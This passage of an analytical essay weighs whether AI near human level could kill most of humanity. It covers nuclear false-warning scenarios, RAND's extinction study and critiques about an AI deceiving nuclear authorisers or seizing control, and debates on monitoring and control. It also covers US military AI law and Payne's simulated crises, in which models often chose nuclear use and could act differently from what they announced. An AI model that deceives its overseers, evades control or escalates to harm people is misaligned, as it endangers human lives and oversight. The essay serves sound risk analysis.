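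He puts the possible casualties "in the millions or more", which could mean billions. His reason for expecting a high toll is that diseases spread on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly. But he offers no estimate near half of humanity. He also mentions a biological danger that might, in the worst case, destroy all life, but he thinks creating it with AI's help would take models far more capable than those available when he wrote.

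Governments could also misuse AI, and Amodei says we should probably worry about that substantially more. His main fear about governments is permanent dictatorship, which might kill far fewer people than an epidemic.

### Misplaced trust in mediocre systems

*Slopworld 2035*, a 2025 essay by the blogger titotal, describes a fictional future in which people destroy their civilisation by overestimating AI that is less intelligent than they are. Companies replace architects, therapists and scientists with chatbots whose work looks good to non-experts. The few experts who remain struggle to fix the chatbots' mistakes.

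In one hypothetical scenario, an AI enthusiast in charge of US military reform takes a chatbot's advice and rebuilds the nuclear warning system with AI. An AI code checker finds no errors, and the system performs well in more than a million hours of simulation. A chief executive asks a chatbot ten times whether connecting the system to the launch controls is a good idea, and each time it answers that nothing can go wrong. A few months later, the system mistakes escaped balloons for incoming missiles and starts a nuclear war.

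In this scenario, the software launches the missiles without anyone deciding to start a war. The decision that matters is the earlier one to connect the software, which people made in good faith after what looked like careful checking. If ten independent reviewers each had a 10% chance of missing the fault, the chance of all ten missing it would be one in 10 billion. Ten answers from the same chatbot offer far less protection, because a chatbot that doesn't understand the fault will probably miss it every time.

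The simulated tests have a similar problem, because even extensive simulation is little help in a situation that the designers didn't think to simulate. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

There is evidence that people trust machines too much. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, describes automation bias, operators' tendency to defer to a machine's recommendations, as well documented. Its example is Lavender, an Israeli system that assigns people a suspicion score. An operator is supposed to review each case before a strike, but reporting from Gaza indicates that these checks have been minimal, even though the system wrongly flags a substantial number of people.

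Automation bias also helps explain why a fairly good system can be more dangerous than a bad one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system is wrong 20% of the time, and its users know this and catch 95% of the errors. Then 1% of its answers are uncaught errors. If a better system is wrong only 5% of the time but its users relax and catch only half of the errors, the figure rises to 2.5%. An excellent system would lower it again, so the danger is greatest at intermediate accuracy, when users have stopped checking carefully but errors are still fairly common.

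titotal gives three reasons for taking the scenario more seriously than the usual ones. It requires much less capable AI, which only has to fool people. It doesn't depend much on whether AI shares human values, since a friendly but incompetent system could kill people too, and its friendliness might put them off their guard. And the problem can persist as AI improves, provided that people's confidence in AI grows faster than its abilities.

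The essay says language models fall short on olympiad mathematics, which is out of date now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Its argument still holds, because it depends on people trusting AI more than its reliability justifies. Success in mathematics may even widen that gap, if officials assume that a system able to prove famous theorems can also judge what a ship is carrying.

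The US military is already spreading AI widely. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, drawing on the CNN report, describes a strategy to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models. Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. This closely resembles the early part of titotal's story, although no government in these reports has given a chatbot access to its launch controls.

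titotal thinks the full scenario is very unlikely. It would take better AI than existed in 2025 and a public far more willing to accept it, and the author expects a backlash and regulation long before the end. It would also go against present policy, since Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

A less extreme version, in which AI leaves leaders with a less accurate view of events, avoids that obstacle. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* treats this risk separately from AI launching weapons by mistake. Of the two, the agreement covers only mistaken launches. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. This version is more likely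 than titotal's, but it gives people a last chance to notice the mistake, as they did with the Chinese ship.

The war in *Slopworld 2035* sends humanity "back to the stone age", which would presumably mean billions of deaths, though titotal gives no figure and doubts that overreliance on AI would literally end the world. The plane crashes, blackouts and shortages of household goods before the war would kill people, but far fewer than half of humanity. The story reaches that scale only because someone connected the software to nuclear weapons.

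## The case that these pathways would fail or fall short

Some sceptics respond that humans are too numerous and too spread out for any available weapon to kill everyone. Others argue that leaders and institutions would never hand control to AI, although people do so in titotal's story.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most careful version of the physical argument is a 2025 study by RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because they thought people were too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out.

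They then tried to prove themselves wrong by analysing how an AI might exploit three threats commonly considered existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer says they were sceptical of the usual approach, in which forecasters guess the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100, often between 0 and 10%. Analysing scenarios at least gives critics specific steps to check.

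Vermeer and colleagues concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's usable farmland.

Disease worried the team more, and they judged it a plausible extinction threat. Natural plagues have never come close to killing everyone, and Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that a deliberately designed disease could probably come close to 100% lethality. They saw the main obstacle as communities that would cut themselves off, because an AI would have to find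 a way to kill those people too.

On climate change, they concluded that speeding up ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise the production of hundreds of millions of tonnes of them while evading international monitoring. An AI no more capable than skilled people seems very unlikely to manage this, since production on that scale would be hard to hide and the warming would give people time to react.

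The starting hypothesis therefore came through in poor shape. Vermeer's verdict is that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about, though "not completely out of the realm of possibility". He also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things, and the team concluded that without all four its project would fail:

| What the AI would need | Why extinction requires it | What changes if the outcome is half of humanity |
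|---|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | Nobody would stumble into killing every last person | A war that starts by mistake could be enough |
| Control of key physical systems | The AI needs the weapons or factories that do the killing | Still needed if the AI acts alone, but military control would supply it |
| Human help, and concealment | People who found out in time would stop it | Less concealment is needed if the killing is quick |
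| The ability to carry on without people | Someone has to pursue the survivors after society collapses | Probably not needed, since nobody has to pursue the survivors |

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems that can scheme and deceive.

The right-hand column of the table goes beyond what RAND set out to study. Vermeer says a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us", because the team was interested only in human extinction. The study is therefore much less reassuring about the risk of most people dying than its headline result suggests.

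A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would kill about 8.2 billion people and still not meet RAND's test for extinction. If 5,000 survivors were enough for the species to recover, extinction would require killing about 99.99994% of people, while killing most of humanity requires just over 50%. RAND's conclusion does not rule out a catastrophe between those two figures.

The obstacles to extinction also give less protection against the death of most of humanity. Isolated communities could save the species even if only one person in a thousand lived in them. But if a disease killed nearly everyone it reached, isolation alone would keep deaths below half only if about half of humanity managed to isolate. Similarly, some farmland would escape radiation in a nuclear war, so some people would probably have food, but that doesn't make it likely that half of humanity would. Some published estimates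 put deaths from the resulting famine in the billions.

The study still offers sceptics some support, because any very large attack, whether or not it aims at extinction, requires control of physical systems and the ability to avoid being stopped. An AI that had to acquire both for itself would probably fail long before it had killed half of humanity. But of the two, the question here assumes that the AI already has control of physical systems.

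### Does an AI have to do the killing all at once?

Researchers at an organisation devoted to existential risk replied that RAND had studied the wrong event. Conquerors, they argued, rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to end resistance. After the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, a country of 9 million surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

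On this view, the event to worry about is the loss of human control, which might involve very few deaths. An AI that had taken control could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might also need little force to take control, because it could spread false beliefs or pay people to help.

The critics also objected to the choice of three threats because they saw no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these. They thought RAND was trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than its own researchers. They also noted that the full study treats two nuclear routes as serious risks, in which an AI deceives the people who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons or gains unauthorised control of the weapons. The main reason the study doesn't call them extinction risks is that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

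One reader answered that this changed the question RAND had set out to answer. RAND had deliberately considered only methods that might cause extinction, and it had never played down the horrors of nuclear war. The reader added that losing control of society would not make nuclear weapons any more able to kill everyone. Even a rogue AI would have limited tools, the reader argued, so critics who think RAND overlooked something should describe a strategy that would work. The critics responded that anyone who rules a population can order one part of it to kill another, as many regimes have done with simple weapons.

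Both sides have a point, but they are partly discussing different kinds of AI. The objection that nobody can predict a superintelligence is a good one against a study presented as covering superintelligence, but it is much weaker for an AI about as capable as a skilled person. Such an AI would probably choose from roughly the same options that human experts can think of, so RAND's method suits it fairly well.

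The Rotterdam comparison is also weaker for AI short of superintelligence. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI that bombed a city with other people's weapons but could not occupy the country might face a furious population with good reason to switch it off. Surrender also does not automatically lead to mass death. Most Dutch people survived the occupation, although the occupiers and their helpers killed roughly three-quarters of the country's Jews. The occupation supports the claim that control makes mass killing possible, but the killing also required a regime that wanted it and thousands of people to carry it out.

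In RAND's later *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes working with Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, to model how AI could gradually erode people's ability to make their own decisions. That loss might never kill anyone, so it is more relevant to who would be in charge than to how many people would die.

### Would leaders give up the launch decision?

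Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, argues in AI Frontiers that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to a machine, now or in the future.

Part of Singer's case is technical. An AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist enemies who fed it false data, and engineers have found that kind of robustness very hard to achieve. It would also have to learn from examples, and there are no data on fighting a nuclear war. Singer accepts that technology may improve and that governments may change or ignore the laws and agreements that now keep humans in charge. He therefore bases his case mainly on politics, which he does not expect to change.

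A decision to use nuclear weapons would be the most important of a leader's life, and Singer thinks people who reach high office are confident in their own judgement. He thinks they would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. Democratic leaders would also face a public outcry. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and a leader who proposed rebuilding a nuclear command system around AI could expect to lose office.

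Dictators have even less reason to share the decision. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer says Chinese leaders want machines that carry out orders from Beijing. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

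Singer also thinks armed forces have little practical use for AI in this role. They want it for fast-moving conventional wars, in which they must find many small targets, strike them and check the results. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance.

This is a strong argument against scenarios in which a government formally gives an AI the power to launch. It is weaker against scenarios in which people act on AI advice. Singer says leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, but the people preparing to board the Chinese ship didn't know they were following a machine's advice.

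The argument also has to hold for every nuclear-armed country, under every future leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the nine has a 99% chance of refusing to delegate over some period, and that their decisions are independent:

0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914

The chance that at least one of them delegates would then be almost 9%. This assumes that the countries decide independently, which may be wrong. If one country's decision led its rivals to follow, a first case would be just as likely, but the consequences would be worse. The damage would also depend on which country delegated, because a small arsenal would do far less harm than a large one.

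Some experts on military AI are less confident than Singer that people will stay in charge. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that competition for speed could eventually push humans out of battlefield decisions, though he thinks this will take decades. He is deeply concerned about automation in nuclear command and control. Designers of these systems face what he calls the "always/never dilemma", because weapons must always work when a leader authorises their use and never otherwise. Automation might make a retaliatory strike more certain but also make an unauthorised one more likely.

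Scharre's argument about speed and Singer's about nuclear launch can both be true. A general who lets software control drones gives up much less power than a president who lets software launch missiles. But a fast conventional war between nuclear powers could leave their leaders with a nuclear crisis they did little to create.

Singer himself has a warning to go with his good news. He believes AI is making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war, for three reasons:

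1. **Arms racing.** Countries could once fall behind and still feel fairly safe. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many. Singer thinks leaders would not tolerate a gap like that in AI, because they believe that whoever leads may win permanently.
2. **Miscalculation.** A government can count an enemy's ships and missiles, but it has no comparable way to measure an enemy's AI. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers and then far more missiles. Singer says both errors contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.
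3. **Speed.** Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide how to respond. Newer missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors can cut this to less than 10 minutes.

The shorter decision time weakens the first half of Singer's argument. His confidence rests on leaders wanting to make the decision themselves, but a leader with six minutes has much less room for judgment and would depend heavily on the warning system. Pressure to automate the response would also grow, even if most leaders continued to resist it.

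Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, doubts that AI will destroy humanity and has called that outcome "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. His comparison might reassure people who fear an uprising of machines, but it offers little reassurance to those who fear that AI will help cause a nuclear war.

### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader institutional argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades as people work out how to use it. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class.

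"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing.

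Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex systems can pass their tests and then fail in use, which is one reason for caution. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

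The sepsis tool is a slightly awkward example for the argument, because hospitals were already using it when outsiders discovered how badly it worked. In medicine, people can find and correct a fault like this after limited harm, but they might have no chance to correct a similar fault in a nuclear warning system.

Their other main claim is that people can control advanced AI without ensuring that it shares human values. They reject requiring a human to approve every action, because the human would either approve actions without scrutiny or lose out to a faster competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use in other fields. Auditors can test a system before release, monitors can watch for unusual behaviour, circuit breakers can halt it automatically, and access rules can limit it to the tools its task requires. They also expect companies to want such controls, because an unreliable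 system is bad for business.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to stories about AI that pursues the wrong goal by arguing that a system would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with serious ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI might behave well until it had power and then turn on people, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

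They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. So they would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters or, for biology, at the point where people try to obtain what they need. This is nearly the opposite of relying on the filters Amodei describes at Anthropic, though a society could use both.

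Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their essay because it involves secret capabilities and "unique dynamics" that they thought required deeper analysis. Their case for slow adoption therefore offers no direct reassurance about nuclear or autonomous weapons. It applies much better to civilian laboratories, where safety rules, liability and cost all slow adoption.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

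The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had focused on the most cautious users, but the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many individuals had started using AI without waiting for their institutions.

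The group also doubts that developers will insist on good behaviour before giving AI a larger role. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social media site X and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. That year the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's maker.

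Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this reply, noting that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Share of working hours is a reasonable measure of AI's effect on the economy but a poor measure of the danger, because a single query can matter a great deal if an official acts on the answer. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has not given it control of anything. The surveys are good evidence that people will quickly start consulting AI, but much weaker evidence that institutions will let it act alone.

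The most relevant objection from the AI Futures Project is that the argument leaves out the military. The group's members consider military competition central to any arms race, so an argument that omits it cannot show that a race won't happen. They add that the US armed forces depend on models from civilian companies, so a government that wants the best military AI may hesitate to slow those companies down, even for good reasons. This seems right, and it also weakens the civilian half of the argument.

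The two sides are closer on control than they appear. The AI Futures Project agrees that auditing, monitoring and similar methods are valuable while AI is "close-to-human-level and remains controllable", but expects them to fail later. It compares a superintelligent opponent to a national intelligence service, which can defeat the precautions that stop most criminals. An organisation facing an intelligence service has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, and developers would likewise have to make sure the AI was on their side.

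If both are right about AI near human level, people could probably control the systems discussed here, provided they tried. Much of the remaining danger would come from people who did not try, or who wanted the AI to kill. Narayanan and Kapoor explain well why a company would avoid an unreliable product, but they have less to offer about a government that fears defeat and thinks an unreliable weapon is better than none.

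The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertain risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. The AI Futures Project replies that people said similar things about COVID-19 in early 2020, when waiting for certainty was a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor cite nuclear war as a risk that is not speculative. By their standard, a claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely deserves more attention than a claim that AI will develop hostile aims.

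In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say the reply mostly did not address their argument. The AI Futures Project's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would not remove the limits on AI's power, because many of those limits, such as missing data and laws, lie outside the system. They also say that controlling AI without first aligning its values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They concede that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

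*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their view, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. The essay also argues that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones. Arguments like this could hasten military adoption, regardless of how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt AI.

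The position has become slightly more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They also want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risk, and call it the most neglected defence today.

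### The view that weaker AI is a stepping stone

Some people who are very worried about AI also doubt that human-level systems would kill most of humanity. They think such systems matter mainly because they lead to something more powerful. In a 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project said it expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. In its scenario, the most important early users of AI are the laboratories that build it, because they can use each model to develop the next.

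Some people in online discussions of AI risk argue that AI near human level might help a sophisticated group cause an epidemic, but that few such groups exist and they face many safeguards. The work is harder than outsiders assume, producing something much worse than natural diseases would be harder still, and AI would speed up the defenders' work as well as the attackers'. By contrast, they argue, a superintelligence, or a vast number of cheap human-level systems working together, would have so many ways to win that blocking any one of them would make little difference.

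This is a sensible reason to spend more effort on superintelligence, but it concerns only weaker AI's share of the total risk. If, to use invented numbers, superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing most of humanity and weaker AI had a 0.5% chance, weaker AI would account for only about 5% of the combined figure. But a 1 in 200 chance of more than four billion deaths would still be one of the largest risks anyone has identified.

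The argument also depends on how superintelligence is defined, since Karnofsky's scenario supports the argument only if its many AI copies together count as a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project itself warns that even if true superintelligence were impossible, people would still face huge numbers of AIs as capable as the brightest humans and running many times faster.

The stepping-stone view also does not cover a nuclear war that begins with a false warning, which requires no superintelligence. The difficulty of biology would not prevent such a war, and a long wait for superintelligence would leave more time for one to happen.

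## How much military control AI has, and how models act in simulated nuclear crises

No nuclear-armed government has announced that it lets AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Armed forces use AI to advise commanders and to help choose conventional targets, and the United States is pressing for more of both. Much of this is secret, so outsiders have to rely on laws, policy documents and the mistakes that become public.

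### Advice, targets and launch

Advice seems to be the most widespread military use of AI. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) lists logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support as tasks armed forces already use AI for. AI that only advises has no authority to use force, but its errors can still matter. In one case, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo nearly led US personnel to board the ship.

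Software that proposes targets has more influence, because the person who approves its list may not have time to question each entry. US forces struck 10,000 targets early in the war with Iran, or about one every four minutes around the clock. Many officers share that work, and the total doesn't show how many of the targets came from AI. But the pace helps explain why critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

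US policy also allows some autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A commander could argue that deciding to deploy a weapon meets this requirement, even if the weapon chooses its target hours later. In June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

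Congress has started to work out the details. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the yearly law that sets military policy. The draft would require that operators can supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

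The act for 2026 had a similar mixture. LawAI, which studies AI law, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many focused on speeding up adoption. Others require the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI and to develop a standard way to assess the models it uses. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the steps members of Congress are taking but think important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

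### Promises about nuclear launch

Governments have limited AI's role in nuclear launch more than in conventional war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Russia's place on the list is doubtful. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that Russia has made no such pledge. The two papers may differ on how explicit a statement has to be to count as a pledge. Whether Russia has made one matters because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and inherited a partly automated launch system from the Soviet Union.

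| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by seven states | Nuclear use without human control | What counts as control, and AI's role in warning and planning |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out a president's nuclear order without human action | How the president reaches the decision |
| Biden–Xi statement of 2024 | AI authority to launch, in the United States and China | Other countries, and uses short of launch |
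| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Any use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch or detonation | AI in nuclear targeting |

The text of Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. It says AI "should not compromise" certain safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This is weaker than suggested by summaries such as Singer's article for AI Frontiers, which mentions the section among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions.

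The section also doesn't keep AI away from the information a president would act on. It says AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, the president ordered retaliation and officers carried out the order by hand, the requirement for human action would not have prevented the war.

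The Biden–Xi statement has a similar gap. In late 2024 the two presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked their position to the requirement for human action in Section 1638. Saying this publicly is useful because each rival may otherwise fear that the other is automating launch decisions. But the statement is not a treaty, and Biden has left office. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because satellite photographs of a missile silo can't show whether an officer or a program would send the launch order. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that future agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

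The Senate committee's draft for 2027 is firmer and would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House committee's version is less specific about autonomous weapons and defers more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress.

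All these limits are strongest at the moment of launch. They do little to stop a leader from acting on bad advice, which is the danger that worries Slovic and Lin.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also limit military use through their contracts. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

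The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. The government made two parallel designations under different laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

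The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army can reasonably worry that a supplier might change its equipment in the middle of a war. But the same ability could let a developer correct a dangerous fault or block a use it considers reckless, so a government that removes the developer's influence has to provide those safeguards itself.

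A company's refusal has limited force because it applies only to its own products, and a competitor can accept the terms. One can also fairly argue that elected governments, rather than businesses, should decide how a country defends itself. Terms that allow "any lawful use" are a problem because they make the law the main limit, and much of the American policy on autonomous weapons is in a directive that the Pentagon is now rewriting.

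The dispute shows that the US government was willing to punish a major supplier rather than accept the supplier's restrictions. This makes it harder to assume that AI companies could keep their systems out of roles they thought unsafe. The dispute did not concern nuclear launch, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to field fully autonomous weapons based on Claude.

### A motive to automate nuclear threats

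Singer thinks leaders would want to keep the launch decision for themselves, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe a reason some might give it up. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. The threat becomes easier to believe if a leader has handed the decision to a computer, since fear of retaliation won't stop the computer.

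They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, they know they must swerve to avoid a crash. Automation takes away the chance to change one's mind, which is why it works as a threat and also why it is dangerous.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partial version called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected an explosion and could not contact the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who would still have to decide whether to launch. The system may remain active in some form.

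In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the same researchers call Dead Hand "fundamentally *defensive*", because it was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the Soviet leaders. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build a similar system for similar reasons. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about offensive use, in which a country could invade a neighbour and announce that its computers would launch nuclear weapons if anyone came to the neighbour's aid.

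They tested this idea with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

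The first experiment, in 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more reluctant to cross Putin's line, and 20% strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9% of the other group. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and more neutral wording, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to intervene was not statistically significant.

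The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament (MPs), gave a different result. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so automation didn't make the threat more credible to them. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

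*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* blurs this difference when it says that automated threats were more credible and made "respondents" more willing to back down. The MPs, who are the closest of the three groups to real decision-makers, were more willing to back down but did not find the threats more credible. Still, a leader who wants to frighten an opponent into backing down may not care why the opponent does so.

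The experiments also made the threat unusually convincing. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real leader would have to persuade the other side that it was on, and might prefer to bluff by announcing an automatic system while secretly keeping the power to stop it. This would preserve much of the threat without giving up control. But if opponents suspected a bluff, the leader might feel pressure to demonstrate a real system.

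Automation could also help an aggressor in a contest of threats by raising the risk of an accidental launch, which gives the other side another reason to back down. Members of the public thought an accidental Russian launch was more likely with the automated system, by over 13 points in the first experiment, although MPs saw no clear difference. The motive to automate therefore seems real, but the experiments measured how people react to such threats, not whether any leader would accept the risk of making one.

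### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

If a government did give AI more influence over nuclear decisions, the AI's tendencies would matter. To study them, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since replaced with newer models. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

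In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. They chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

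Payne recorded how often each model crossed four thresholds, listed here from lowest to highest: nuclear signalling (alerts and shows of strength), tactical use (limited use of nuclear weapons, typically on the battlefield), threats of strategic nuclear strikes, and strategic nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two.

| Threshold crossed at least once in a game | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
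|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
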